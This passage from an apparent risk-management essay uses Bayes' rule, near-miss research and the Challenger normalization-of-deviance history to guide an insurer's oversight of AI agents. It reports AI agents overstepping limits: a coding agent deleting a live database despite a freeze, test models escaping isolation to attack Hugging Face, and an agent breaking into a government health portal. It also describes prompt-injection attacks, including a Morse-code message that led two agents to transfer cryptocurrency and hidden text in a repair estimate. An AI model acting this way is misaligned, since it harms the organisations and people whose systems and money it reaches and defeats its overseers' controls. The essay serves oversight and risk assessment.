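The executives in both articles have something to gain from their opinions. Technology companies that use or sell agents benefit if customers see the failures as exceptions, and the security firms in CRN's article benefit if customers see a pattern. These motives are a reason to look at the facts of each incident, though they don't make either side wrong.

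Lowery told Alspach that many organizations lack a reliable inventory of where their agents operate, which identities they use, what data they can reach and what actions they can take. Without that inventory, a manager can't compare the company's agents with the one involved in an incident, and so can't know that the incident is irrelevant.

### How much an incident elsewhere should change the estimate

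Dismissing an incident is sometimes correct, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, shows when. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. Here the hypothesis is that one of the insurer's agents will cause a serious loss in the coming year, and the evidence is an incident at another company.

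Another company's incident is evidence about the insurer only if the two have something in common that affects the risk. If they share a weakness, the other company's failure is more likely if the insurer is heading for a loss than if it isn't. If they share nothing relevant, the incident is equally likely either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

Suppose the insurer starts with a 2% chance of a serious loss, or odds of 1 to 49. A weakly relevant incident might have a ratio of 1.2, which raises the odds to 1.2 to 49 and the probability to 1.2 ÷ 50.2, or about 2.4%. An incident with a ratio of 5 raises the odds to 5 to 49 and the probability to 5 ÷ 54, or about 9.3%.

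The difference can determine whether a control is worth its cost. At $50 an hour, the insurer's 3,000 hours of human approvals would cost $150,000 a year. If a serious loss would cost $3 million, a 2% annual chance of one gives an expected loss of $60,000 a year, and a 2.4% chance gives about $72,000. At either rate, even approvals that prevented every loss would cost more than they saved. At 9.3%, the expected loss is about $278,000, and the approvals would pay for themselves if they prevented a little over half of it. A cheaper control might have been worth adding before any incident. For example, removing an agent's unused permission to delete records takes perhaps an afternoon.

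People who hear a good story tend to forget the starting probability. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants read personality sketches and judged how likely each person was to be an engineer or a lawyer. One group believed that 70% of the people were engineers, and the other believed 30% were. By Bayes' rule, the first group's odds that a person was an engineer should have been 5.44 times the second's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. A manager who has just read about Hugging Face could make the same mistake by asking only how much the insurer resembles the story.

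Companies can also underestimate their risk by dismissing incidents one at a time. If five independent incidents each have a ratio of 1.2, their combined ratio is about 2.5, which raises a 2% chance to about 4.8%. A company that ignores each incident because its ratio is close to 1 will still think its risk is 2%. Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the incidents are separate pieces of evidence. OpenAI's and Anthropic's test incidents came from similar hacking tests with faulty isolation, so an insurer shouldn't count each as wholly new information.

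These ratios are judgments, because nobody has enough records of agent failures to calculate them. Two sensible people could disagree about whether an incident deserves a 2 or a 4. Writing down a range is still useful because they would then be disagreeing about particular facts that someone can check.

### Which facts make an incident more relevant

The likelihood ratio depends mainly on whether the two companies' agents use the same model, have the same permissions, do the same kind of task and run with their safeguards on. The table compares two incidents with the insurer's 12 agents, assuming those agents run on a released OpenAI model.

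| Fact | Replit deletion | Hugging Face intrusion | Insurer's 12 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Replit's coding agent of July 2025 | Several OpenAI models under test | A released OpenAI model |
| Permissions | Could delete a live database | No permission to leave the test environment | Can change live policies and claims |
| Task | Building software | Attacking computer systems | Processing policies and claims |
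| Safeguards | Ordinary product settings, plus a freeze that the agent ignored | Usual model safeguards reduced | Usual model safeguards on |

An incident is more relevant to a company that uses the same model, because a flaw in the model can appear wherever it is used. Using a different model is less reassuring than it may seem, since models from several developers have been involved in incidents. The version also matters. Anthropic told SC Media UK that its most recent model had stopped pursuing the test's goal when it realized it was in a real environment, which is mildly reassuring only for companies using that version.

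Permissions limit how much harm a shared flaw can do, and here the insurer's agents resemble Replit's.

An agent is more likely to repeat another agent's behavior if it does a similar task. Attacking another company might help a model pass a hacking test, but it would do little to help an agent update addresses. The address agent could still take a harmful shortcut in its own work, such as overwriting a record it can't reconcile.

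The insurer's agents still have the model safeguards that OpenAI had reduced, which is a real difference between the two cases. But isolation is a separate safeguard. The isolation around OpenAI's models failed while it was supposed to be working, and Anthropic's had a gap that nobody intended. An insurer that depends on isolating its agents can't dismiss either failure by saying that somebody had turned the safeguards off.

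On these facts, the Replit deletion should get a higher ratio than the Hugging Face intrusion, even though it got less attention and did less damage. Its age lowers the ratio somewhat, since models and products have changed since July 2025. The insurer could defend a ratio of 2 or 3 for Replit and 1.2 for Hugging Face.

### A short relevance test

Woods and colleagues recommend looking for similarities below the surface of an incident, because every event is unique if one describes it in enough detail. A company can do this with four questions:

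1. What had to be true for the incident to happen? Leave out the names of the company and the product. For Replit, an agent could delete live data, and only an instruction told it not to.
2. Which of those conditions exist here?
3. Would each difference have prevented the harm or made it much smaller?
4. Can someone prove today that the difference exists, and what would end it?

The third question exposes most comforting differences, and the fourth exposes those that exist only on paper. Here is how the insurer's managers might try to dismiss the Replit deletion:

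| Claimed difference | Would it have mattered? | Proof to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| "We aren't a software company." | No. The agent needed only access to live data. | None needed |
| "Our staff are more careful." | Probably not. The agent acted against its instructions. | None needed |
| "Our agents can edit records but not delete them." | Partly. An agent can still destroy data by overwriting it. | An export of current permissions |
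| "We back up every night." | Yes, if the backups work. The insurer would lose a day's changes at most. | The date and result of the last full restoration |
| "Our agents work on a copy, and a person approves each batch of changes." | Yes, if the person really checks the batch. | Access settings and a sample of rejected batches |

If nobody can produce the proof within about a week, the insurer should treat the incident as relevant until someone does. If the proof is good, the head of operations can reasonably leave the agents as they are. The insurer should record the decision, its date, and the change that would reopen it, such as giving the agents direct access to live records.

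## Interpreting an incident that did little damage

A manager can accept that an incident is relevant to the company and still be reassured by how little damage it did. In experiments, people tend to be reassured by near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but by chance did not. Whether this reassurance is mistaken depends on what prevented the harm and how much people already knew about the risk.

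### Why people feel safer after a near miss

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) first asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a failure, or a near miss, where luck prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both higher than the manager whose mission failed. Before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, it had near misses of its own, in which flights with damaged O-ring seals landed safely.

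Psychologists call this outcome bias, and the finding has replicated well. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) had 692 people rate decisions in medical scenarios. Participants rated the same decision higher when it turned out well than when it turned out badly. The original 1988 experiment had the same result with only 20 participants.

A good result can be fair evidence of a good decision when the reviewer doesn't know what the decision maker knew, but it adds little when the reviewer has all the facts. Suppose an engineer at the insurer lets an agent delete records without checking which database it is connected to, and the agent empties a test database. The decision was as careless as it would have been with a live database, but because only test data was lost, the engineer's manager may never ask about it.

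Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Students ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day how much risk of wheel damage to accept. According to the paper's online supplement, both groups saw data on past failures, but only one read a paragraph about near misses. The program could show estimates of wheel damage, and payoffs gave the students a reason to take the game seriously. Those who had read about near misses were more likely to choose the riskier option.

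To explain this, Dillon and Tinsley distinguished calculated risk, the probability of failure that someone works out from the data, from felt risk, which is how dangerous the situation seems. The near misses lowered felt risk but did not necessarily lower people's estimates of the probability. Similarly, someone who has cycled for years without a helmet can quote the accident statistics correctly and still feel safe.

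If that is right, an auditor who asks the head of operations for a probability may get the same answer before and after a lucky escape. The auditor would learn more from the head of operations' decisions, by comparing the requests for agent access they approved in the months before and after.

The researchers got similar results with hurricanes. ASIS International's *Prior near misses make people overconfident in emergency situations* (2011) describes an experiment in which about 100 MBA students and other people interested in risk had to decide whether to buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past near misses, another heard about one the year before, and a third heard about near misses in each of the past three seasons.

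Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who had experienced a near miss chose less insurance, with some choosing none, and were less willing to evacuate. This was true of both the general public and experts in risk analysis and natural disasters, so a company's risk manager may react the same way.

### A disaster that did not occur, or one that almost happened

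*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people feel protected when they interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but vulnerable when they interpret it as a disaster that almost happened. For example, a homeowner whose street comes through a storm untouched may decide that the area is safe. If the storm drops a tree on the empty car next door, the homeowner is more likely to think about who could have been sitting in it.

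Tinsley and colleagues studied household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises during hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, with participants whose expertise in the hazards varied. In the hurricane and oil-drilling studies, people who saw an earlier event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger the next time and made riskier choices, such as skipping precautions. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged precautions. The drilling study is the closest to a decision about AI agents because the hazard comes from an organization's own operations rather than the weather.

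In an experiment reported in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015), people who learned of a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than people who had heard nothing or had heard about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Those who learned of the harmless near miss became more optimistic, but their general willingness to take risks stayed the same. A cautious manager could therefore approve something risky after a harmless near miss without becoming less cautious by temperament.

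In this line of research, people who heard about an alarming near miss took precautions about as often as people who heard about no near miss. Telling the insurer's board that an incident was almost a disaster may stop the directors from relaxing, but somebody still has to propose a specific control and say what it costs.

### Whether companies behave like the people in the experiments

In an experiment, one person usually makes a hypothetical decision in a few minutes. At the insurer, several people review decisions about agents, and they can look at logs and ask for more time. They might correct one manager's false comfort, but they could also reinforce it if they all want the project to go ahead. The effect also appeared among NASA participants and risk experts, so it isn't confined to students, but they were still responding to scenarios, and their own budgets and jobs did not depend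 on their answers.

Airlines provide better evidence about organizations. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed US commercial airlines from 1990 to 2007, using a statistical method that allows for lasting differences between airlines. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or another airline's. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without a clear warning of serious danger.

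Madsen said in The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety* (2016) that airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry, but that those "considered benign might be slipping through the cracks." Some may really have been benign, in which case ignoring them did no harm. But the airline results match the experiments closely enough to suggest that organizations have the same weakness as individuals.

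The finding about other airlines' accidents is encouraging because it shows that companies can learn from failures elsewhere. But airlines have advantages that most users of AI agents lack. They fly similar aircraft under a common regulator, and investigators publish detailed accounts of what went wrong.

There is also evidence against the general pattern. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of the research for people who work on disasters, includes a 1998 study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter. They looked at evacuation in 1996, when Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina and Hurricane Fran followed. They found no "cry wolf" effect, meaning that Bertha's miss did not make people less likely to respond to Fran. Residents facing a real storm may pay more attention than people reading about an imaginary one.

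A company also has to hear about its near misses before it can interpret them. Jung (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, studied radiation oncology staff, whose mistakes can give a patient the wrong dose, and found that they did not process or report all near misses equally. The same could easily happen at the insurer, where a claims handler who notices an agent about to pay the wrong customer might just cancel the payment without reporting it.

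The experiments are good evidence that a harmless outcome can make people too comfortable. They don't show how large the effect is in a company, so I wouldn't use them to predict that a particular board will relax after a particular incident.

### Reading the Medicare breach both ways

The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026 did little known damage. Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable," as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) also reported that the prime minister was extremely concerned. A manager at another company could use the same facts to support either reading:

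| Fact | A disaster that did not occur | A disaster that almost happened |
|---|---|---|
| The files | Investigators found no evidence that the agent reached personal information | The agent retrieved non-public files without authorization |
| The task | The agent was doing health research and had no instruction to attack anything | An ordinary research task was enough to lead to a break-in |
| The reach | The government confirmed a breach of one portal | Three other government systems may have been compromised |
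| The response | OpenAI found the incident and reported it | The agency did not learn of it until September |

Some of the reassuring evidence is provisional. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes Albanese as saying that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage." He said this three months after the break-in, but "at this stage" leaves room for a worse finding.

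The task matters most for other companies. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reported that it was health research, not a hacking test. If the insurer has an agent that collects public statistics on accident rates, that agent is doing roughly the same kind of work.

A manager can choose between the readings by asking what kept the damage small. If the portal's defenses stopped the agent before it got to personal records, some of the controls worked, and the incident is mildly reassuring about systems with similar controls. But if the portal had no personal records, the damage was small because of where the agent happened to go, and an agent that entered a claims database the same way could do far more harm.

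The insurer can also ask this about its own incidents, and it usually has the logs to answer. If the agent had no permission to delete the file, a control prevented the damage. If somebody happened to be looking at the screen, the incident report should record that as luck, even though the outcome was the same.

### What a year without a serious loss proves

Suppose the insurer's 40 agents finish a year of 600,000 runs without a serious loss. That sounds like strong evidence that they are safe. Medical researchers have the same problem when no patient in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect, and they use a shortcut called the rule of three. If an event did not happen in *n* independent trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. For the insurer:

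3 ÷ 600,000 runs = 1 serious loss per 200,000 runs

At 600,000 runs a year, that comes to three serious losses a year.

Three is the average yearly rate above which a year without serious losses would be surprising. If serious losses happen independently and average three a year, the chance of a year with none is e⁻³, or about 5%. If they average one a year, the chance is about 37%.

Three a year is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as a forecast. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety evidence, warns that the rule can make side effects nobody has observed look more common than they are. The insurer may have good reasons, such as tight permissions and tested backups, to think its true rate is far lower, but the clean year alone doesn't justify that conclusion.

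More runs per year would not lower the annual limit of three. With 6 million runs, the limit per run would be ten times lower, but there would be ten times as many runs. Only more clean years, or records from similar companies, can lower the annual limit. In the last section, the insurer put the company's chance of a serious loss at 2% a year. The company would need about 150 clean years (3 ÷ 0.02) to support that figure with its own record.

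The calculation also assumes that someone would notice a loss. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm whenever a trial reports none. *Missing data as data* makes a similar point about burglaries. If no one in a city reports a burglary, that is stronger evidence that none occurred when 99% of residents have answered than when 10% have.

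The insurer would probably notice an emptied database within the hour, but not an agent that slowly overwrites old claims with wrong amounts. If staff check a random sample of 60,000 of the year's runs for that kind of error and find none, the upper limit on the error rate is 1 in 20,000 runs, or 30 runs a year.

### When a clean year is evidence of safety

The insurer's logs may be more informative than its total number of runs. Suppose they show that controls caught 60 out-of-scope actions during the year, such as an agent trying to change a policy it had no reason to open. Under NIS2, the European Union's cybersecurity directive, these would be near misses if they could have compromised data or services, because the definition includes events that somebody prevented, not only those avoided by luck.

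Suppose also that each of the 60 actions had a 2% chance of getting past the controls and causing a serious loss. The chance that none did is:

0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30

So the insurer would have a year with no serious losses about 30% of the time, even though its controls allow an average of 1.2 a year (60 × 0.02). A manager could easily mistake such a year for proof that the controls were good enough.

But the manager could reasonably reply that each out-of-scope action tests the insurer's controls, and that the insurer should become more confident in them if they keep working. The rover players had failure data, so a few lucky escapes should not have changed their view of the risk much. The insurer doesn't know how often its controls fail, so it can learn more from each test.

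Bayes' rule shows how much more confident. The table compares three levels of control, assuming that the 60 events are independent:

| Chance that each action gets through | Average serious losses a year | Chance of a clean year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 2% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 5% | 3 | 4.6% |

A clean year is about 16 times as likely with controls that fail 0.5% of the time as with controls that fail 5% of the time (74% ÷ 4.6%). Suppose the head of operations considered only those two failure rates and began the year thinking there was a 20% chance that the lower one was right, or odds of 1 to 4. After the clean year, the odds would be 16 to 4, or an 80% chance, so the head of operations would be right to feel safer.

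The same year is much weaker evidence about smaller differences. It favors the 0.5% controls over the 2% controls by only about 2.5 to 1. Even the 0.5% controls leave a 26% chance of at least one serious loss in the next year if the agents attempt another 60 out-of-scope actions. The insurer's 2% annual estimate can be right only if no more than about one such action in 3,000 ends in a serious loss. That may be true if most of the actions would have been harmless anyway, but someone should read the 60 log entries to check.

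### When the evidence expires

A clean record is evidence about the agents and controls that produced it, and the insurer can change either one in an afternoon.

Suppose the insurer's vendor replaces the model on 1 October. If the 60 events were spread evenly over the year, only 15 involved the new model. Based on those 15 alone, the clean record favors the strong controls over the weak ones by about 2 to 1, down from 16 to 1. Some of the older evidence may still be useful, since a database that blocks all deletions will block them from any model. But a reviewer who has learned to spot the old model's typical mistakes may miss the new one's, and a more capable model may find a way around a control that its predecessor never tested.

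If the insurer widens its claims agents' permissions to let them issue payments, the 60 events are still evidence of how well it protects records, but they are very weak evidence of how well it protects money. Each failure could also cost more. The insurer should treat the payment controls as untested, even if the agents have behaved well for years.

The 16 to 1 figure also depends on the events being independent, but they may share a cause. Perhaps 50 of the 60 came from one badly configured agent that kept trying to open the same forbidden folder, and the same access rule stopped it every time. Those 50 attempts amount to roughly one test of one rule. Adding the other ten makes 11 tests, and the ratio drops to about 1.7 to 1. A shared cause can also make several controls fail together. If one administrator account manages the access rules, the logs and the backups, an agent that obtains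 that account's password could get past all three.

The insurer can replace expired evidence without waiting another year by copying its systems, using invented customer data, and having staff make the agents attempt actions that the controls should stop. By the rule of three, 600 independent attempts with no failures would put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.5%. The attempts would need to use different routes and target different systems, because repeating one attempt 600 times would provide little more evidence than making it once.

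## Spotting exceptions that have become normal practice

If the insurer relaxes a control because of a clean year, next year's managers will judge the agents against the relaxed version, and after another clean year they may relax it again. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. People come to accept a departure from a safety standard as normal because nothing bad has followed. The near-miss experiments tested how a lucky escape affects one person's judgment, while Vaughan studied an organization that made such judgments for years and wrote them into its standards.

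NASA's space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that were supposed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

NASA and Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the boosters, had known about damage to the O-rings for years. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, found that they repeated the same sequence of decisions launch after launch. It went roughly like this:

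1. Engineers inspected the boosters after a flight and found damage they had not expected, which they treated as a signal of danger.
2. They assessed the damage officially, with measurements, tests and calculations.
3. Engineers and managers agreed that the risk was acceptable.
4. The damage they had accepted became the baseline for judging later flights.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back, and the sequence started over.

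In its June 1986 report, the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident detailed the history of the O-rings. The original design allowed for no damage, because nobody expected hot gas to touch the seals.

| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a seal on the second shuttle flight | Left it out of the top-level review for the next flight |
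| 1982 | The backup seal might not work once pressure built up | Reclassified the joint as one whose failure could destroy the shuttle, then waived the rule requiring a backup |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints on one flight | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and accepted some on future flights because a seal missing 0.095 inches had held in a test |
| January 1985 | On the coldest launch so far, gas got past main seals and heat reached a backup seal | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
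| June 1985 | A main seal from an April flight had lost 0.171 inches and had never sealed | Imposed a "launch constraint," then waived it for six flights in a row |

The 1984 standard had a margin of less than 6%, and the seal engineers examined in June 1985 had eroded by almost twice the supposed maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, told the commission that the maximum applied only when the main seal had worked, which this one hadn't. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested that the result should have cast doubt on the whole analysis, including the figures for the type of joint that later failed on Challenger.

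One of NASA's precautions made the damage more common. Before each launch, technicians forced air into the joints to check for leaks, and NASA raised the pressure to make the check more reliable. But the higher pressure blew holes in the putty that protected the O-rings from hot gas. The share of flights with seal problems in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56% after the first pressure increase and to 88% after the second.

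On the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol engineers argued against flying in the cold. Managers looked at the temperatures of earlier flights with damaged seals and saw no pattern. The commission that investigated the accident later included the flights without damage in the comparison. In the type of joint that failed, seals had suffered heat damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer, but on all four at 63°F or colder, and Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

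### Why NASA's reviews did not stop the launches

The physicist Richard Feynman, another member of the commission, called NASA's decisions "a kind of Russian roulette," in which NASA treated each safe return as a reason to lower the standard. The commission also concluded that managers had broken rules. Vaughan expected to agree, and said in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that the accident had looked like "a typical case of misconduct."

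In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan explains that she changed her mind after learning from NASA's records that the supposed violations she examined had followed the agency's procedures. A launch constraint required an extra review before a flight, and a waiver was a signed document showing that the review had taken place. The phrase "acceptable risk," which had astonished Feynman, also appeared in the risk assessments for other parts of the shuttle. Under a NASA procedure written before the first flight, engineers had to decide whether the risks that remained after all precautions were acceptable.

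Engineers and managers had also reached these decisions together. The engineers who opposed Challenger's launch had prepared the charts that justified earlier launches, and they had believed those flights were safe. That belief distinguishes normalization of deviance from deliberate corner-cutting, in which people know they are taking a chance.

Even if Vaughan's account is right, NASA's process was flawed. An 18-page briefing that named cold as a concern had been cut to a single chart, with no mention of temperature, by the time it reached the top-level review. NASA's rules required staff to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, but the commission found they hadn't. Five days before the launch, staff also mistakenly marked the O-ring problem as closed. Brian Russell of Thiokol told the commission he had recommended closing it, while engineers were still looking for a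 fix, "because I was asked to do it."

Some people had seen the danger clearly. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had warned in July 1985 that a seal failure could cost lives. After reading Vaughan's manuscript, he objected, "You make us sound like puppets." The complaint is fair, because an explanation based on culture and structure can make individual warnings seem pointless. The warnings were worth giving, even though the people who gave them could not stop the flights.

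Auditors need different methods to find normalization than to find deliberate corner-cutting. When staff knowingly cut corners, they break the written rule, and an ordinary compliance check may catch it. Under normalization, staff may be following the rule exactly, because someone has loosened it and signed the change. NASA reviewed its boosters before each flight, so an auditor who checked only whether those reviews took place would have found no violation.

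Vaughan's *System Effects* compares the loss of the space shuttle Challenger with that of Columbia in 2003 and describes how engineers came to discount warnings. Some warnings were mixed, because a flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none. Others seemed weak because they came from circumstances that looked unlikely to recur. Eventually damage was so frequent that engineers took it as a sign that the shuttle was behaving as predicted. NASA did stop flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct, so its staff were not indifferent to danger.

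The insurer could lose track of a warning in the same way. Suppose an agent overwrites a customer's address with an old one. The team rewrites the agent's instructions, and the error doesn't recur for three weeks. When it happens again, the file involved is oddly formatted, so the team blames the file. By summer it happens every Monday, and a claims handler corrects the addresses that morning.

### Trusting a model because no attack has worked yet

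The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to companies that trust the output of AI models. The programmer Simon Willison quoted Rehberger's essay in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (10 December 2025). Rehberger argued that companies let models take consequential actions even though models do not follow instructions consistently, especially when an attacker can supply some of the text they read. These actions usually go well, so companies relax their checks or drop human review because "it worked last time."

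Both of them worried about prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. For example, a claimant could add a line of tiny white text to a repair estimate, instructing the insurer's claims agent to approve the payment.

Past success is even weaker evidence here than it was for the O-rings, which at least faced hot gas on some flights. If no claimant has ever tried the trick, a year of correct payments doesn't test it, so the rule of three gives no upper bound on how often it would work. The risk can also jump overnight, because one person who finds an instruction that works can share it with thousands of others.

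Rehberger argues from observation, so the argument can't show how many companies have dropped human review for this reason. But it describes a mistake that a company can check for by asking whether anyone has tried to attack its agents and what happened.

### Which of NASA's problems an ordinary company shares

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, September 2026) identifies four mechanisms behind the Challenger disaster, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. It argues that all four are at work in the companies that develop advanced AI. They don't all apply equally to a company that only uses agents.

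Production pressure is pressure to deliver or deploy that makes safety work look like delay. AI developers face it because they compete with one another and because the United States and China are rivals. The insurer faces it because it has a backlog of claims and perhaps a budget that already includes the agents' savings. In both settings, the pressure can reverse the burden of proof. NASA's engineers once had to show that a flight was safe, but by 1986 anyone who objected had to show that it was unsafe. Once the insurer has budgeted for agents that work without approvals, a manager who wants the approvals back will have to prove that they are needed.

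False assurance from past success probably carries over most directly, because any company can have a clean record. Developers may treat each uneventful release as evidence that the next, more capable model is safe. Their customers can then feel doubly reassured, because the vendor's model passed its tests and nothing has gone wrong at their own company. The insurer might give a new model the old one's write access without anyone deciding to. Barkett and colleagues recommend requiring new safety evidence for each generation of systems, whatever happened with the last.

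Structural secrecy means that an ordinary division of labor keeps safety information from the people who could act on it, without anyone hiding it. At Three Mile Island, operators handled minor faults with informal workarounds until their daily practice differed greatly from the written procedures. The claims handler who fixes addresses every Monday is doing something similar. When an insurer buys an agent from a vendor, the division of labor extends to another company, which may know about a weakness that the insurer doesn't.

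The fourth mechanism, weaker independent oversight, fits less well. AI developers largely define and run the evaluations that are supposed to limit them, which Barkett and colleagues compare to Boeing's employees doing much of the safety work for their own regulator. An insurer already has a regulator and outside auditors who don't depend on the AI vendor, although they may know little about agents. Oversight is more likely to weaken inside the company, if the department that saves money by using agents also chooses which of their runs to check. NASA's safety offices got their money from the activities they oversaw. According to the Presidential Commission, nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the discussion the night before the Challenger launch.

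Companies that use agents can also fix problems much faster than NASA could. Thiokol expected some of the better designs for the joint to take several years, but the insurer can restore a human approval step in an afternoon if it is willing to pay for the reviewer's time.

### How small changes add up

Suppose the insurer decides to pay for human approvals of the 12 agents that can change live records. The agents complete 180,000 runs a year, and people review all but 5% of them. Each quarter, the claims department asks to exempt a few more kinds of task, and the head of operations lets the unreviewed share grow by a tenth. After *n* quarterly reviews, the share is:

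5% × 1.1ⁿ

| Time | Unreviewed share | Unreviewed runs a year |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5% | 9,000 |
| 1 year | 7.3% | 13,200 |
| 2 years | 10.7% | 19,300 |
| 3 years | 15.7% | 28,200 |

The first review raises the share from 5% to 5.5% and saves about 15 hours of work a year, a change hardly worth arguing about. Even the twelfth adds less than 1.5 percentage points. But by then the share has more than tripled in three years, and if the reviews continued in the same way, people would be checking nothing after eight years.

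Each review compares the request only with the previous quarter. The insurer could also compare it with the original 5%, for example by requiring a new board decision before the share goes above 10%. That rule would first apply at the eighth review, two years in.

### When a looser rule is justified

A well-managed company could produce the same figures. New models are often more reliable than the ones they replace, and paying people to check work that no longer needs checking wastes money.

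Suppose one run in 1,000 contained a harmful error at the start, so about nine errors a year got through unreviewed. After three years, the insurer would still have about nine a year if the rate had fallen to one in 3,100, which is a plausible result of better models over that time.

The insurer can find out by checking a random sample of 9,400 unreviewed runs. The sample should contain about nine errors at the old error rate and about three at the new one. If the old rate still held, a sample this size would contain three or fewer errors less than 2% of the time. The check would take about 157 hours, roughly half the time the looser rule saves in a year. If the newly exempted tasks include payments, the insurer should also consider how much harm each error does, since a wrong payment can do more harm than a wrong address.

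Barkett and colleagues suggest another way to tell learning from normalization. Rule changes should follow new safety information if an organization is learning, and competitive events if it is normalizing exceptions. The insurer could date each of its 12 changes and check what came just before it. Changes that followed test results look like learning, while changes that followed a backlog or a budget deadline deserve a closer look. Barkett and colleagues call this only a partial test, and a deadline can prompt a change that good evidence also supports.

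### How far the comparison with Challenger goes

All three cases in the paper ended in disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose them because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and acknowledge that the cases show how the process works, "not how often they end in failure." As with the factory fire, the cases leave out organizations that ignored similar warnings and had no disaster.

NASA had put more than 700 shuttle parts in the same risk category as the boosters, and Vaughan notes that many parts had anomalies on every mission. Most of the flaws that NASA accepted never destroyed a shuttle. A company that finds an accepted exception to its own rules therefore has reason to investigate it, but not to assume that an accident is coming.

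Some evidence of normalization comes from outside the famous accidents. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in the oil and gas, nuclear, aviation, healthcare and rail industries, which found signs of it in all five. This shows that the pattern is widespread, but not how often it causes harm. Vaughan later studied air traffic control, which the author note to Vaughan (2024) calls a "negative case" because the system mostly gets things right. This work helps answer the complaint that she looked only at failures, but studying one successful system doesn't establish a failure rate either.

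Another objection is that many companies never had a standard for AI agents to deviate from. NASA began with a design that allowed no erosion. If the insurer gave its first agent broad access in the first week, the access was too broad from the start and nothing has drifted. Barkett and colleagues reply that where no mature standard exists, common practice becomes the standard. That is a real danger, but calling it normalization of deviance stretches the term.

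Most companies have older rules to compare current practice with. Perhaps the insurer requires a supervisor to approve any payment over $5,000 that a claims handler makes in their first six months. If an agent can pay $20,000 on its first day, the company is not holding it to the standard it sets for people, and somebody should be able to explain why. A company that never had a relevant rule needs to write one.

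### Did anyone care before a big loss?

In a December 2025 post about Rehberger's essay, Willison asked whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused real economic harm that made headlines. The following month, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agent security within a year. Even someone who understands normalization well can be subject to it. Willison admitted to running such agents with almost complete control of the computer, and to feeling reassured each time that "my computer doesn't get wiped."

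Prompt injection caused a public loss in May 2026. According to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a Morse code message on X that tricked two AI agents, Grok and Bankrbot, into transferring cryptocurrency worth between $150,000 and $200,000. The economic harm was real, but far smaller than that of a disaster like Challenger.

The year's biggest headlines were about the Hugging Face intrusion, which Willison describes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026). It was a different kind of failure, because nobody had given OpenAI's models a malicious instruction. In late July, Platformer wrote in *A big week for AI denialism* that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied.

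That judgment came early. Anthropic's search of its own records, OpenAI's pause in training, and the questions boards were asking by October show that people did care, even without an enormous financial loss. But much of the response was about test environments and escaped agents. A company could follow all the advice on isolating tests and still have a claims agent that obeys hidden text in a repair estimate.

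The Hugging Face incident is also an imperfect example of normalization. Knowledge at OpenAI was divided, which fits structural secrecy well, and the decision to continue the test after June's alert looks like tolerating a warning. But showing normalization would require a longer record of OpenAI accepting similar behavior and treating each acceptance as the baseline for the next.

### Signs of drift that an auditor can look for

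An auditor needs records going back to the agent's first approval, because drift is hard to see in a single quarter's records. Each sign below can have an innocent explanation, which the company should be able to document.

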